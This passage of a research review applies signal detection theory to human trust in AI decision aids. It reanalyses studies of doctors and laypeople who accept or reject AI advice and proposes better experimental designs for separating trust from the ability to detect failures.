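Knocton and colleagues present the steadier criterion as a benefit of informing people, but it is hard to say which group responded better. An ideal user with an unaided d' of 2, for whom both errors were equally bad, would have lowered c by about 0.05, which is between the two groups' changes. Aided participants were slightly less accurate (81% and 82%) than they had been in their second unaided block (84%), so it isn't clear that more trust would have helped them.

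Du, Huang and Yang (2019) report that people used a decision aid more appropriately when they knew its predictive values or its overall chance of being right than when they knew its hit and correct rejection rates. This makes sense because people can work out the predictive values from those rates only if they also know how common signals are.

### Trust from one decision to the next

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tracked people's trust in a simulated AI across a series of 30 problems. Twenty doctors diagnosed simulated patients, and 60 laypeople answered science questions. On each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the participant did on the next problem, if the participant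 and the AI initially disagreed on that problem.

People with more trust accepted more advice, both correct and wrong. Across the three groups, trust correlated with accepting wrong advice at .50 to .78 and with rejecting correct advice at −.74 to −.90. These correlations are between averages at each level of trust. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so trust would predict a single decision much less well.

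The figures reported for the doctors allow a rough estimate of failure d'. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

| Doctors' trust | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about .92 | .68 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| High | .74 | about .40 | 0.90 | −0.20 |

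The two approximate rates also include decisions made at moderate levels of trust, so both values of d' are probably a little too low. Even so, the criterion differs by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, while d' is almost the same. We should expect this because the simulation set the AI's correctness separately for each problem, so trust left over from one problem contained no information about whether the next answer was correct.

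The low-trust and high-trust rows may also include different doctors. A doctor who trusted the AI little throughout would contribute decisions only to the low-trust row. Part of the difference in criterion could therefore come from differences between doctors rather than from changes in trust.

### Using trust to decide when to explain

Srinivasan and Thomason also used the ratings to decide when to intervene. The AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tested this first with simulated AIs and then with a language model, Llama 3.1, which helped two groups of 30 people answer science questions.

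| With the language model | No intervention | Explanations based on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Sum of both error rates, low and high trust combined | 84% | 68% |
| Accuracy, low and high trust combined | 58% | 68% |

The first two rows could both reflect a change in criterion, with distrustful people becoming more willing to accept and trusting people more willing to reject. The third row suggests that people also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. H − F, which equals one minus the sum of the error rates, rose from .17 to .32. A difference of .32 requires a d' of at least 0.82. If d' had already been that high without explanations, the rates in the first two rows imply that H − F would have been at least .23, rather than the observed .17. Assuming that d' was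 the same at low and high trust, with equal numbers of decisions at each, d' rose from about 0.5 to about 0.85.

This result is more favorable to explanations than the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, which found no clear change in d'. Timing may partly explain the difference. In the experiments with simulated AIs, giving an explanation whenever the AI disagreed with the person was less helpful than giving one only when trust was low or high. In either case, the explanations gave people more evidence about the answer, so the improvement doesn't show that more suitable trust alone raises d'.

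Srinivasan and Thomason also tried making people wait ten seconds before they could accept or reject the advice. When trust was high, this pause reduced errors, although it gave people no new information. It may have raised D by making them look at the question again. When trust was low, showing people a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking did not help.

### How noticed failures affect trust

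Detecting failures can also change trust. Madhavan and colleagues reported in 2006 that trust falls most after failures that people find easy to spot. Knocton and colleagues suggest that people who see an obvious error may decide they could do better alone. A failure also tends to lower trust more than a success raises it, so trust in a reliable aid can depend heavily on the few failures that people notice.

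Without feedback, the number of automation failures people notice depends on their d' for telling failures from correct outputs. Suppose three people with different d' values use an aid that is right 90% of the time, and they never learn the correct answers. Each uses the cut-off that is ideal for her d' when accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a correct one. Each then judges the aid's reliability from the share of outputs she accepted.

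| Failure d' | Outputs rejected (of 1,000) | Reliability as she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 8 | 99% |
| 1.68 | 46 | 95% |
| 3.00 | 89 | 91% |

The woman with the highest d' has the lowest and most accurate opinion of the aid. A researcher who tested these three people would find that average trust falls as failure d' rises, and that people with well-calibrated trust are better at catching failures, even though trust had no effect on anyone's ability.

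Differences between aids can produce the same negative relationship between trust and failure d'. If one aid makes obvious errors and another makes subtle ones, users of the first will have a higher failure d' and will probably trust it less. Trust and task d' are often positively related, because a better aid raises both trust and the joint performance of person and machine. Two studies could therefore correctly report opposite correlations between trust and "d'" if one measured failure d' and the other measured task d'.

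### Designs that can separate cause from effect

The main experiments differ in what the researchers varied and when they asked about trust.

| Task | What the researchers varied | When people rated trust | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting products | Quality of the aid, feedback | After training and after the test | Task d' |
| Finding mines | Type of error, information about it | After each aided block | Task d' |
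| Judging flight routes | Accuracy of the risk estimates | At the end | Task d', Brier score |
| Screening subway bags | Reliability, type of alarm | After each block | Task d' |
| Diagnoses and science questions | Explanations, pauses | After each problem | Acceptance of right and wrong advice |

When people rate their trust after making their decisions, the failures they noticed may already have affected it. Asking beforehand avoids this, but their ability to tell failures from correct outputs may still have shaped their trust during training. Experiments that change the aid have a different weakness, because they change both trust and the difficulty of the task. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed something other than the aid. Information about false alarms raised trust without changing task d', and feedback raised task d' without changing trust. None of these experiments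 reported failure d', so they don't show what happens to it.

Some researchers infer trust from behaviour instead of asking about it. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students run a simulated drill while an aid sounded an alarm to signal that a cart was ready. Four versions of the aid had the same d' (2.32) but different alarm rates. Students responded to about 97% of alarms with every version. Checking the cart had little downside, so they had reason to respond even if they distrusted the aid. Their response rate is therefore evidence that they depended on the aid, but almost no evidence of whether they trusted it.

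People's opinions of their own calibration are another weak substitute, because someone who never notices failures could sincerely report that their trust perfectly matches the system's performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* relied on such opinions because the study had no measure of the system's performance.

A better experiment would give everyone the same outputs and randomly vary only what they hear about the aid's past record. If trust affects the criterion alone, people who hear a better record should reject fewer outputs, both correct and faulty, with no change in failure d'. Participants would also rate their trust in each output before learning whether it was correct. Researchers could then treat these ratings like confidence ratings and calculate how well they separate faulty outputs from correct ones.

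Frequently rating their trust probably wouldn't change people's behaviour much. Srinivasan and Thomason compared people who rated their trust after every science question with people who never did. From their figures, failure d' within disagreements was 0.63 with ratings and 0.53 without, and the criterion was almost identical in both groups.

Studies that correlate trust with d' across individuals would need many more people than most of these experiments had. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .20 would require about 194 participants if d' could be measured without error. If each participant saw only ten failures in 100 outputs, measurement error would raise that number to about 356.
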